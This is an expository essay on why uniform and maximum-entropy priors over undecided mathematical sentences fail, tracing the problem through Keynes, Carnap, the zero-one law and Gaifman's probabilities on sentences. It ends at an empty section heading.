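# Why uniform and maximum entropy priors over undecided mathematical sentences break down

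## What an undecided sentence is, and what a prior over sentences must do

Probability theory usually deals with facts that an observer has not yet seen, such as a hidden card or tomorrow's weather. In mathematics, someone can know every definition and rule that bears on a statement and still not know whether it is true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. A prior over mathematical sentences is the set of probabilities an agent gives such statements before it has a proof or a refutation. The simplest candidates are neutral priors, which either treat every unsettled sentence alike or have the greatest entropy consistent with the theorems already proved.

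The 2013 post *logical uncertainty kind of a proposal at least*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that has ten seconds to name a digit and wins a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends in that digit. Ten seconds is too short for the calculation, but guessing is still better than not answering. A prime of that size is odd and not a multiple of 5, so it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Nothing obvious favours any one of these, so a probability of 1/4 for each looks sensible. The digit was already 3 before the game began, and no random process chose it.

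*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a computer whose program we know. We may be uncertain about the output because the input came from a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case only observation helps. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we are uncertain because we haven't done the calculation. We can remove that doubt by thinking for longer, without new observations.

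### Sentences, proofs and models

Logicians make "statement" precise by fixing a formal language. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, for the next number after a given one, for addition and for multiplication, along with variables that range over numbers and the logical words "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→), "for all" and "there is". A sentence is a formula in which every variable is governed by a "for all" or "there is". For example, "x is even" is not a sentence, because its truth depends on x, but "there is an x such that x + x = 6" is. The language can also express statements about primes and decimal digits, though at some length.

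Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It contains the basic rules for addition and multiplication and, for each property the language can express, an axiom of induction: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all numbers have it. There are infinitely many such properties, so PA has infinitely many axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule of inference. A computer can check any proof and can run through all possible proofs one by one, without end. PA ⊢ A means that A has a proof from the axioms of PA.

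A model of PA is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary natural numbers form the standard model. Nonstandard models contain these numbers and also extra elements larger than all of them. Each sentence is either true or false in a given model, so the sentences true in that model form a complete theory, which is a consistent set that contains, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Kurt Gödel proved that a sentence has a proof from PA exactly when it is true in every model of PA (the completeness theorem). He also proved that PA is not complete (the incompleteness theorem), so some sentences are true in some of its models and false in others.

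### Two ways for a sentence to be undecided

At any moment, an agent has found only finitely many proofs. A sentence is undecided for the agent if the agent has neither proved nor refuted it so far. This can happen for two different reasons.

The robot's question illustrates the milder one. A known procedure finds the trillionth prime, and PA can justify each step, so PA proves "the trillionth prime ends in 3" and refutes the nine rival sentences. The robot lacks only the time to work this out. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with an example of the same kind, the 10^100th digit of π, although computing that digit is beyond anyone's resources.

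An independent sentence is one that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The usual example is "Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent", which one can write as the claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. PA cannot refute it either, because everything PA proves is true of the ordinary numbers, and no ordinary number encodes such a proof. The sentence is true in the standard model and false in some nonstandard models, where an extra element satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1".

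The form of some sentences guarantees that a search for a proof or refutation will end, as with sentences about the output of a program that certainly halts. For a claim that some number has a property a computer can check, the search will end if such a number exists, because PA can prove the claim by checking that number. If no such number exists, the search may never end. It follows that if a sentence of the form "every number passes this check" is independent of PA, it is true of the ordinary natural numbers, because PA could refute it by checking any counterexample.

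In general, an agent cannot tell which kind of undecided sentence it is facing. If a program could always recognise independent sentences, we could use it to find out whether any sentence A has a proof. If the program reports that A is independent, A has no proof. Otherwise, a search will eventually find either a proof or a refutation. But Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program decides provability in arithmetic. So a method for assigning probabilities has to work without first sorting sentences by kind.

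### The rules of coherence

Probabilities on sentences should at least fit together. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state two rules for a function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If PA ⊢ ¬(A ∧ B), then P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

In words, theorems get probability 1, and probabilities add up over sentences that provably exclude each other. P is coherent if it obeys both. The familiar rule for negation follows in two steps. PA proves ¬(A ∧ ¬A), so rule 2 gives P(A ∨ ¬A) = P(A) + P(¬A). PA also proves A ∨ ¬A, so by rule 1 the left-hand side is 1, and therefore

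$$P(A) + P(\neg A) = 1.$$

A similar argument shows that a sentence is at least as probable as any sentence that provably implies it. Suppose PA ⊢ A → B. Then A and ¬B are mutually exclusive, so P(A ∨ ¬B) = P(A) + P(¬B) = P(A) + 1 − P(B). No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). If PA also proves B → A, then P(B) ≤ P(A), so provably equivalent sentences have equal probability.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) points out, P(A) and P(B) do not determine P(A ∧ B). If both are 1/2, the conjunction can have probability 1/2 (if B is A), 0 (if B is ¬A), or anything between. Coherence alone therefore does not single out a prior, and neutral priors are supposed to fill this gap.

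### Logical omniscience

In another respect the rules are far too strong, because they require logical omniscience, which means giving probability 1 to everything that follows from what one accepts. Let D be the sentence "the trillionth prime ends in 3". D has a proof, so rule 1 gives it probability 1, even if nobody has found the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point using implication. If a remote digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

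A coherent agent can still be uncertain about independent sentences. Yuan credits the logician Haim Gaifman with a theorem that the coherent assignments giving every theorem of PA probability 1 are exactly those in which P(A) is the chance that A is true in a randomly drawn model of PA. Such an agent can be uncertain only about which model it is dealing with. A provable sentence is true in every model and a refutable one in none, so their probabilities must be 1 and 0. "PA is consistent" is true in some models and false in others, so its probability may be 1/2.

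A coherent prior does not help someone bet on the digits of π. An agent with such a prior can learn, since if it comes to accept that PA is consistent, it can discard the models in which PA is inconsistent. But nothing in the prior corresponds to thinking for another minute and finding a proof, because the prior already includes the result of every proof. The statistician L. J. Savage raised this difficulty in 1967 against his own theory of probability as personal degree of belief, and the philosopher Ian Hacking took it up the same year. Savage observed that, to comply with the theory, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

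One natural way to relax the requirement is to apply the rules only to relations that the agent has proved. The agent may then give A a higher probability than B until it proves A → B. Garrabrant and colleagues trace versions of this idea to Hacking and point out that it leaves open what the probabilities should be before the agent finds a proof. The question of a prior therefore arises both for an ideal reasoner, who has all the proofs but is unsure about independent sentences, and for an ordinary reasoner, who is unsure about nearly everything. Researchers have proposed neutral priors for both.

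### Entropy, and why neutrality appeals

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the usual measure of how much uncertainty a distribution contains. If n outcomes exclude each other, one of them must happen, and they have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where an outcome of probability 0 contributes nothing. Take the four possible last digits of the trillionth prime. With 1/4 on each, every term is 1/4 × 2, and the entropy is 2 bits. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 it is 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1.75 bits. These are also the average numbers of yes-or-no questions that an efficient questioner needs to find the digit. In the lopsided case it pays to start with the favourite, and the saving is a quarter of a question.

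No distribution on four outcomes has more than 2 bits, and in general the uniform distribution has the greatest entropy when there are no constraints. The proof needs only the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality at x = 1 and nowhere else. The uniform distribution on n outcomes has entropy log₂ n, and for any other p

$$H(p) - \log_2 n = \sum_{p_i > 0} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{n p_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2} \sum_{p_i > 0} \left( \frac{1}{n} - p_i \right) \;\le\; 0.$$

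Both inequalities become equalities only if every pᵢ is 1/n.

Constraints usually change which distribution has the most entropy. Suppose an agent considers two sentences A and B and has proved nothing about them. Each of the four combinations of true and false gets probability 1/4, so P(A) = P(B) = 1/2. If the agent then proves A → B, the combination "A true, B false" is ruled out and the remaining three get 1/3 each, so P(A) = 1/3 and P(B) = 2/3. The maximum entropy prior is the distribution with the most entropy among those that satisfy the agent's constraints.

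Maximum entropy is attractive because high entropy means little information, so choosing the maximum seems to add nothing beyond what one has proved. The LessWrong post describes the aim as "don't make stuff up". Any other choice seems to need a defence. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that one would distrust a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, note that prior knowledge seldom fixes the probabilities of all sentences, and they find it natural to fill in the rest in the least dogmatic or biased way. They use relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution departs from a chosen starting one.

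The trillionth prime may be an unusually favorable example for the neutral view, though. One reader of the LessWrong post objected that, by a theorem, the last digits of primes are spread evenly over 1, 3, 7 and 9 in the long run. An agent that assigns probability 1/4 to each digit will therefore do well over many such questions, but only because of a fact about primes that it never used. The reader contrasted this with the number of smooth structures on n-dimensional space, which is roughly the number of essentially different ways to do calculus there. There is exactly one for every n except 4, where there are uncountably many. It is hard to see how assigning equal probabilities would lead anyone to expect this.

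### Four tests

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is unclear what would count as success. They say researchers have usually listed properties that a good reasoner should have and checked which can be satisfied together. Four of these properties matter most for neutral priors.

First, a prior should never make "A and B" more probable than A alone, because a bookmaker can take a sure profit from anyone whose betting prices break this rule. A prior should also avoid giving long conjunctions too little probability. If an agent treats axioms as independent coin flips, ten of them together have probability 1/1024, and the infinitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) together have probability 0. Conditioning on evidence can't raise a probability of 0, so the agent could never come to believe PA. A good prior should therefore give all the axioms together a positive probability.

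Two agents with the same knowledge should also not disagree merely because they use different vocabularies. But they can if each spreads probability evenly over its own list of answers. An agent that divides the robot's question into "3" and "not 3" gives 3 a probability of 1/2, while one that divides it into the four digits gives it 1/4.

A prior should also allow learning from examples. After an agent has checked that a thousand numbers have some property, it should expect the next one to have it too, and it should usually be more confident that all numbers do. If about a tenth of the digits of π so far have been 7s, that is a reason to assign a probability of about 1/10 to a 7 at a position too far out to compute. Hutter and colleagues consider confirming "for all" sentences one of the main purposes of a prior.

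The last test is computability, which requires a program that can produce the probabilities to any desired accuracy. A weaker property is limit computability, where a program's guesses eventually settle down but nothing signals when they have done so. Mercier and colleagues object to the weaker property because the user never knows, at any finite stage, how far off the current guess is. Computability conflicts with coherence. *Embedded Agency* notes that no computable distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory, and PA is rich enough. Any program that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic must therefore break one of the two rules of coherence somewhere.

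## Equal probability for every sentence or every possible world, 1921 to 1976

The simplest neutral prior gives probability 1/2 to every undecided sentence. An agent that has neither proved nor refuted A knows no more about ¬A. Exactly one of the two is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, and an even split seems the only fair one. This argument applies the principle of indifference, an old rule that gives alternatives equal probabilities when one knows no reason to prefer any of them. The Victorian logician W. S. Jevons applied the rule to "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive", whose subject means nothing to most readers, and held that 1/2 was the only reasonable value.

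### One half for everything

The economist John Maynard Keynes published an objection to the rule in 1921. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. By the rule, "this book is red" has probability 1/2, and so do "this book is black" and "this book is blue". But the book can have only one of these colours, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 3/2.

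The digits of π produce the same contradiction in arithmetic. Let A, B and C be the sentences that the 10^100th digit of π is 1, that it is 2, and that it is 3. We have neither proved nor refuted any of them. PA proves that no two of them are true together, so the addition rule for exclusive sentences applies, and

$$P(A \vee B \vee C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) = \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

No probability can be greater than 1. Two of the sentences are enough to produce a contradiction. "The digit is 1 or 2" is also undecided, so the rule gives it probability 1/2, but adding the probabilities of "the digit is 1" and "the digit is 2" gives 1. This happens even if the agent is not logically omniscient, because it only needs to have noticed that a digit cannot be both 1 and 2.

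One might hope that the rule is at least safe for independent sentences, which no amount of calculation would settle. It isn't. Consider these three:

- PA is inconsistent.
- PA is consistent, but PA together with the extra axiom "PA is consistent" is inconsistent.
- PA together with that extra axiom is consistent.

PA proves that exactly one of the three sentences is true. Applying Gödel's theorem once to PA and once to PA with the extra axiom shows that PA can neither prove nor refute any of them. Their probabilities should add up to 1, but the rule makes them add up to 3/2.

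The rule keeps coming back all the same. In 2014 a LessWrong member, BenjaminFox, built it into a larger proposal, *An Attempt at Logical Uncertainty*, which sets the probability of a true sentence by the length ℓ of its shortest proof:

$$P(\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2^{-\ell}.$$

An axiom has a proof of length 1, so it gets probability 1. The probability falls towards 1/2 as the proof gets longer, and a true sentence with no proof gets exactly 1/2, as if its proof were infinitely long. A false sentence gets 1 minus the probability of its negation. BenjaminFox defended the value 1/2 by appealing to the symmetry between a sentence and its negation. One reader objected in the comments that the probabilities of three independent and provably mutually exclusive sentences would then add up to 3/2, and BenjaminFox conceded the point.

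Another commenter objected to the rule using conjunctions. Suppose that A, B and "A and B" are all independent, and that each has probability 1/2. Then "A and not B" and "B and not A" both have probability 0, so a coherent agent would have to be certain that A and B are either both true or both false. Keynes had made the same objection, arguing that if "this is red" and "this is a red book" both have probability 1/2, then whatever is red must be a book. The commenter added that using proof length causes another problem. If A's shortest proof has five lines, A has probability 17/32. Proving "A or B" may take six lines, which gives it a lower probability, 33/64, although A implies "A or B". Calculating any of these numbers also requires finding the proof first, and anyone who has found it may as well be certain.

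### Equal weight for each possible world

Keynes thought the principle of indifference could be saved by applying it to the right list of alternatives. "Red" and "not red" are a bad list because "not red" splits into "black", "blue" and so on, which are alternatives of the same kind as "red". In another of his examples, we don't know which country a man comes from, and we have no information about populations. The principle makes him as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France, so he is twice as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But if we apply the principle directly to "the British Isles" and "France", the two are equally likely. Keynes therefore barred the principle wherever we know that one of the alternatives splits into smaller possible alternatives of the same form.

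Possible worlds pass this test, at least in a small language. A language with one predicate P and names a, b and c for three objects has the basic sentences P(a), P(b) and P(c). A possible world settles whether each is true, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, and no sentence in the language divides a world any further. If each world has probability 1/8, the probability of a sentence is the share of worlds in which it is true.

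This prior is coherent as far as pure logic goes. A logical truth holds in every world, so its share is 1. Two sentences that exclude each other hold in separate sets of worlds, so their shares add, and the sum cannot exceed 1. The colours of Keynes's book therefore no longer get probabilities that add up to more than 1. With the predicates "red", "black" and "blue" and one object, there are eight worlds. If we strike out the four that give the book more than one colour, the book is red in one of the remaining worlds, black in another, blue in another and none of these in the last, so each colour gets 1/4.

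In his 1945 paper *On Inductive Logic*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap traced the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, published in the same year as Keynes's objection. To find the probability that one sentence gives another, Wittgenstein counted the ways of assigning true or false to the basic sentences that make both hold, and divided by the number that make the first hold. If there are no constraints, equal weights also have the greatest entropy. Carnap remarked that Wittgenstein had not examined the consequences of this definition, which turn out to be bad.

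### Learning from examples

Suppose we look at a and b and find that both have the property P. Two worlds are left: one in which c also has P and one in which it does not. They started with equal weights and still have equal weights, so the probability of P(c) is 1/2, the same as before we looked at a and b.

Carnap's alternative gives equal weight to each possible count of positives, then divides each count's weight equally among the worlds with that count. With three objects, the count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each count gets 1/4.

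| Objects with P | Number of worlds | Weight of each world, worlds equal | Weight of each world, counts equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two positives the same two worlds remain, but now one of them weighs three times as much as the other:

$$P(\text{c has P} \mid \text{a and b have P}) = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/12} = \frac{3}{4}.$$

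If every possible world has equal weight, examining some objects doesn't change the probabilities for the rest. Carnap gave an example with 101 objects, 100 of them already examined. The probability that the last one has a given property is 1/2 whether all, 50 or none of the first 100 have it. This is because giving worlds equal weight amounts to tossing a separate fair coin for every basic sentence, and past tosses of a fair coin carry no information about the next one. Carnap called this prior "entirely inadequate", because adopting it would mean never letting experience influence one's expectations. If each possible number of objects with the property has equal weight instead, finding the property in all 100 examined objects raises the probability for the last one to 101/102.

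Keynes had already faced this choice and made the opposite one. In an example he took from Johannes von Kries, two cards from different packs lie face down, and we turn one over and see that it is black. If every arrangement of colours is equally likely, the other card is black with probability 1/2. If "two black", "one of each" and "two red" are equally likely, the probability is 2/3. Keynes held that only the arrangements could be treated as equally likely. An urn with four balls can be half black in six ways but a quarter black in only four, so we don't have the same information about the two counts. He saw that on this view the colour of one ball is no evidence about the others, and he accepted that. Keynes's condition therefore removes the contradiction about the book, but applying it down to the smallest alternatives gives a prior that makes it impossible to learn from examples.

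Carnap thought that only its consequences could ultimately justify giving equal weight to counts. He had given up the principle of indifference because it led to contradictions. The counts also differ conspicuously in their logical features, and no appeal to ignorance could show that they deserve equal weights. He did see compelling reasons to treat all objects alike, so that it never matters which ones we have examined, but equal weight on worlds does that too. This candid defence gives up neutrality, because someone who puts extra weight on worlds whose objects are alike expects, before seeing any evidence, that objects will tend to resemble one another. Without some expectation of that sort, we could not learn about unexamined objects from examined ones.

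For a single predicate, Carnap's prior reproduces a rule that goes back to Laplace: if s₁ of the s objects examined so far have the property, the next one has it with probability (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2). Laplace's rule leads to contradictions if one applies it to every property whatever, since it starts "P₁ and P₂ and P₃" at 1/2 along with each of its parts. Carnap's general formula is

$$\frac{s_1 + w}{s + k},$$

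where k is the number of combinations of the basic properties and w is the number of combinations that the property in question covers. With three basic properties k is 8, so the conjunction starts at 1/8 and two positives out of two bring it to 3/10. The choice of basic properties clearly matters here, and relabelling the predicates can change the answer.

### General laws

"All n objects have P" is true in exactly one of the 2ⁿ worlds, so equal weights on worlds give it probability 2⁻ⁿ. For ten objects that is 1/1024, and for a hundred it is less than 10⁻³⁰. Equal weights on the number of objects that have P give it probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/11 for ten objects and 1/101 for a hundred.

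Evidence raises the law's probability in both cases, but in different ways. Suppose we have examined s of the n objects and all s have P. With equal weights on worlds, the law now has probability 2 to the power −(n − s). This is higher than before only because fewer objects remain unexamined, and each of those still has a probability of 1/2 of having P. With equal weights on counts, the law has probability (s + 1)/(n + 1). If there are a million objects, a thousand positives raise it from about one in a million to about one in a thousand.

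In an infinite domain, both priors give a universal law probability 0, however many positive instances we have seen. Carnap knew this and did not think it mattered much. He argued that an engineer who calls a law of mechanics reliable means that this bridge will not be an exception, not that the law has no exception anywhere in space and time. The prior can make the claim about the bridge as probable as one likes. This defence is reasonable for bridges but weaker in arithmetic, where the undecided sentence is often the general law itself. A mathematician who asks whether every number has some property will not be satisfied with a high probability that the next number has it.

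### Letting the number of objects grow

Often we don't know how many objects there are, only that there are many. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) handle this case with the random-worlds method. For each number N, they consider every N-object world that fits what the agent knows and find the fraction of these worlds in which a sentence holds. They then take the limit of this fraction as N grows.

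The method works well for drawing conclusions about individuals from statistics. Suppose the agent knows that about 80 per cent of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and that Eric has jaundice. In every world that fits this knowledge, about 80 per cent of the jaundiced patients have hepatitis. Swapping Eric with another of these patients gives another world that fits, so Eric is equally likely to be in any of their places, and the probability that he has hepatitis is about 0.8. But the agent must get the 80 per cent figure some other way, because it cannot learn the figure from a sample with this prior. Bacchus and colleagues say they consider learning very important but have largely concentrated on other things.

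For sentences that name no individual, taking the limit has a drastic effect.

### The zero-one law

Suppose the language has one relation R between two objects, such as "x admires y". With n objects there are n² ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and so 2 to the power n² worlds. Three objects give 512 worlds. Giving every world equal weight is the same as tossing a fair coin for each ordered pair to decide whether R holds.

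Consider the sentence "some x is related to every y". A particular x is related to all n objects only if n coins all land the right way, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are n candidates for x, and the probability that at least one of them succeeds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

$$\mu_n(\text{some x is related to every y}) \le n \cdot 2^{-n}.$$

μₙ is the share of n-element worlds in which a sentence holds. The bound is just under 1/100 for ten objects and about 1/50,000 for twenty, and it tends to 0 as n grows.

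The sentence "every x is related to some y" fails only if some x is related to nothing. For a particular x, this again requires n coins to land one way, which happens in a share 2⁻ⁿ of the worlds. There are n choices of x, so the sentence fails in a share of at most n · 2⁻ⁿ of the worlds. It therefore holds in a share of at least 1 − n · 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows.

One limit is 0 and the other is 1 because of the zero-one law. If the language contains only relations, including one-place predicates such as P, then for every sentence the share of n-element worlds in which it holds tends either to 0 or to 1 as n grows. According to *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023), Yuri Glebskii announced the law at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Moscow in 1966. Glebskii, Kogan, Liogon'kii and Talanov published a proof in *Range and degree of realizability of formulas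 in the restricted predicate calculus* (1969), which cites the *Tractatus*. Ronald Fagin found the law independently in his doctoral work and published it in *Probabilities on Finite Models* (1976).

Fagin's proof rests on a family of sentences that we can call extension conditions. Pick any m different objects, and pick a pattern of relations that one further object might have to them and to itself. The corresponding condition requires that, wherever we find m objects of the right kind, some further object fits the pattern. For a single two-place relation, the pattern fixes 2m + 1 coin tosses, so a given candidate fits with probability 1/2 to the power 2m + 1. The other n − m objects are independent candidates, and there are at most nᵐ ways to pick the m objects. The condition therefore fails with probability at most

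$$n^m \left( 1 - \frac{1}{2^{2m+1}} \right)^{n-m}.$$

As n grows, the second factor shrinks much faster than the first grows, so the probability of every extension condition approaches 1. For example, with m = 1 and a hundred objects, the bound is about 0.0002.

The remaining step uses Haim Gaifman's theorem that the extension conditions are the axioms of a complete theory. If two infinite worlds satisfy all the conditions and we can list each world's objects one after another, we can match up the objects one at a time, alternating between the two lists. Each time we need a partner for the next object, an extension condition guarantees that the other world contains one with the right relations to everything matched so far. The completed matching makes the two worlds copies of each other, so no sentence can be true in one and false in the other. The conditions therefore prove or refute every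 sentence. A proof uses only finitely many conditions, and each condition has limit 1, so a sentence has limit 1 if they prove it and 0 if they refute it.

Equal weights were meant to express ignorance, but as a prior, their limit makes us certain about every sentence that names no object. "Some x is related to every y", for example, gets probability 0, and an agent that reasons from the limiting probabilities can never raise it. The prior is computable, however. Gurevich (1993), in *Zero-One Laws*, reports that a program can always find out whether a sentence's limit is 0 or 1, although this is probably very slow in the worst case. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of its input. By contrast, no program can decide for every sentence whether it is true in all finite worlds.

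### Whether equal weight on counts escapes the law

Fagin credits Carnap with the first result of this kind. Carnap found that, for languages with only one-place predicates, his own prior gives every purely general sentence a limit of 0 or 1. Convergence can be slower than with equal weights on worlds. With n individuals, "everything has P" gets probability 1/(n + 1) under Carnap's prior and 2⁻ⁿ under equal weights, and both tend to 0 as n grows.

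The two priors agree even more closely when the language has relations between two or more objects. The analogue of a count is then a structure, which is a world without the labels that tell its objects apart, and Carnap's definition gives every structure equal weight. Fagin proved that equal weight on structures leads to the same limit as equal weight on worlds, for every sentence in a language of relations. This happens because almost every large structure lacks symmetry, meaning that no reshuffling of its objects leaves all the relations unchanged. Such a structure corresponds to exactly n! worlds, one for each way of numbering its n objects. Since nearly all structures correspond to the same number of worlds, equal weights on structures give nearly equal weights on worlds.

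This also undoes the repair for learning. If we have examined a hundred pairs of objects and found that R holds for all of them, then as the total number of objects grows and this evidence stays fixed, the two priors converge and the probability that R holds for the next pair goes back to 1/2. Even predictions about the one-place property P return to 1/2 if the language also contains R. Carnap stated the definition for relations too but worked out most of the theory only for properties, so the result of 3/4 for three objects belongs to an unusually favourable kind of language.

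### Names, functions and conditions

The restriction to relations is essential. If c is the name of an object, "c has P" holds in exactly half of the worlds for every n. Function symbols can produce stranger values. Let F assign to each object some object, with all n possibilities equally likely. The probability that F assigns no object to itself is

$$\left( 1 - \frac{1}{n} \right)^n,$$

which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37. The language of arithmetic contains both a name and function symbols, so the law does not cover it as it stands. We can replace the functions by relations, such as "y is the next number after x", but then we need axioms to make these relations behave like functions. A random relation connects every x to exactly one y with probability (n · 2⁻ⁿ)ⁿ, so in the limit these axioms have probability 0.

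That alone need not defeat the random-worlds method, which applies the agent's knowledge at each n before taking the limit. Fagin gives an example where this works, in which the agent knows that either everything has P or nothing does. Only two worlds satisfy this for each n. Their share of all worlds approaches zero as n grows, but "everything has P" has probability 1/2 among them at every n.

Under other conditions, the probability has no limit as n grows. Let E be a sentence that is true only if R sorts all the objects into pairs, which requires n to be even. Let O be a sentence that is true only if R sorts all but one of the objects into pairs, which requires n to be odd. For n of at least 2, some world satisfies "E or O". Once the agent knows "E or O", the probability of E is 1 for even n and 0 for odd n.

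### Arithmetic has no finite worlds

The difficulty with PA is more basic, because no finite world satisfies it. According to PA, 0 is not the next number after anything, and different numbers have different next numbers. But if n objects all have different next objects, those next objects include all n objects, so 0 is one of them. The probability of a sentence given PA would be the number of n-element worlds in which both hold, divided by the number in which PA holds. This is 0/0 for every n, so there is no sequence of values whose limit we could take.

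Finite substitutes for arithmetic also fail to give every sentence a stable truth value. One such substitute is addition on a clock with n hours, where counting past the last hour leads back to the first. Gurevich mentions the sentence "every number is the double of some number". It is true on a five-hour clock but false on a twelve-hour clock, where doubling never gives 1. The sentence is false for the ordinary numbers, but on a clock it is true exactly when n is odd, so its truth value never settles as n grows.

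We could also start with infinitely many objects and toss a coin for every pair to decide whether they are related. Gurevich explains that with probability 1 we get the same structure, apart from the names of the objects. In that structure every object is related to infinitely many others, but "next number" must relate each number to exactly one. The axioms of arithmetic therefore have probability 0 here too, and the usual formula for conditioning on them again divides by zero.

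## Gaifman's probabilities on sentences, 1964 to 2004

PA has no finite worlds, so we cannot find a sentence's probability by counting the worlds in which it holds. In *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), Gaifman instead gave probabilities directly to the sentences of a first-order language. First-order languages, including the language of arithmetic, have variables that range over objects but not over properties of objects. According to his Columbia University faculty page, Gaifman had been Carnap's research assistant on the foundations of probability and took a doctorate under the logician Alfred Tarski in 1962.

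### From sentences to models

Gaifman is credited with the theorem that an assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent exactly when it gives each sentence's chance of being true in a randomly drawn model. It is easy to show that a random draw always gives coherent probabilities, because theorems are true in every model and sentences that exclude each other are never true in the same model. The converse, that every coherent assignment comes from some random draw, is harder to prove.

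A small example shows how to recover the draw from the numbers. Take a language with one predicate P and two names, a and b. An agent gives "a has P" probability 0.6, "b has P" probability 0.5 and "both have P" probability 0.4. Then "only a has P" must get 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, "only b has P" must get 0.1, and 0.3 is left for "neither has P". These four numbers add up to 1 and none is negative, so we can read them as the chances of drawing a model of each kind. If the agent had given "both have P" a probability of 0.05, "neither" would have come out at

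$$1 - 0.6 - 0.5 + 0.05 = -0.05,$$

and no random draw has a negative chance of anything.

We can list all the sentences of a full language as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, even though there are infinitely many, because each is a finite string of symbols. We then build a theory at random by going down the list. We add A₁ with probability P(A₁), and otherwise add its negation. We do the same for each later sentence, using its conditional probability given the choices already made. In the example, we add "a has P" with probability 0.6. We then add "b has P" with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 if "a has P" went in, and with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4 if its negation did. The total probability of adding "b has P" is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which is the probability the agent assigned to it.

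A coherent agent gives probability 0 to any set of choices that contradict each other, so the process never makes such choices. The finished list contains each sentence or its negation. It is also consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the choices, so the contradiction would have appeared at some finite stage. The list is therefore a complete theory, and by Gödel's completeness theorem it has a model. If the agent gives every theorem of PA probability 1, then every theory the process builds contains PA.

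Hutter and colleagues prove the correspondence for higher-order logic, in which variables can also range over properties and functions. Their proof depends on the same fact about finite proofs, which logicians call compactness. It shows that the agent's probabilities determine the random draw uniquely, but only as far as sentences can distinguish between models. If exactly the same sentences are true in two models, the probabilities do not determine how to divide the weight between them.

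### When every object has a name

In the example, coherence requires only that the probability of "everything has P" be at most 0.4, the probability that a and b both have P. It can be anything from 0 to 0.4 because a model may contain a third, unnamed object, which may lack P even if a and b both have it.

That freedom looks wrong for the natural numbers, where every object has a name: 0, 1, 2 and so on. "Some number has φ" is true there exactly when "0 has φ" is true, or "1 has φ", or one of the others further along. We would like to say that the sentence is equivalent to this infinitely long disjunction, but a first-order language has only finite sentences. Gaifman imposed the equivalence on the probabilities instead:

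$$P(\text{some number has } \varphi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\varphi(0) \vee \varphi(1) \vee \cdots \vee \varphi(n)).$$

By negation, the probability of "every number has φ" must equal the limit of the probability of "all numbers from 0 to n have φ" as n grows. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work in 1966 to a language that allows infinitely long conjunctions and disjunctions. Mercier and colleagues trace the name "Gaifman's condition" to Scott and Krauss.

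The condition holds whenever we draw only models in which every object has a name. The set of models in which some number up to n has φ grows with n, and it eventually includes each model in which some number has φ. The probability of the set therefore converges to the probability that some number has φ.

Hutter and colleagues prove a converse. For each formula φ, the gap between the two sides of the condition is the probability of drawing a model in which "some number has φ" is true but no named number has φ. If the condition holds, this probability is 0 for every φ. There are only as many formulas as natural numbers, so these probabilities still add up to 0. The condition is therefore equivalent to certainty that every true existence claim has an example we can name.

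Without the condition, an agent may never become convinced of a general law, however many examples it sees. Suppose an agent gives "every number has P" probability 0.3, but the probability that the first n numbers all have P falls only to 0.5 as n grows. As the agent sees more positive instances, its confidence in the law approaches 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and never exceeds it. The remaining 0.4 belongs to models in which every named number has P but some nameless object does not, and no check of a named number can rule these models out. Hutter and colleagues show that confidence in a law tends to 1 under growing evidence exactly when the law's initial probability is above 0 and the condition holds for it.

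### Simple sentences fix all the others

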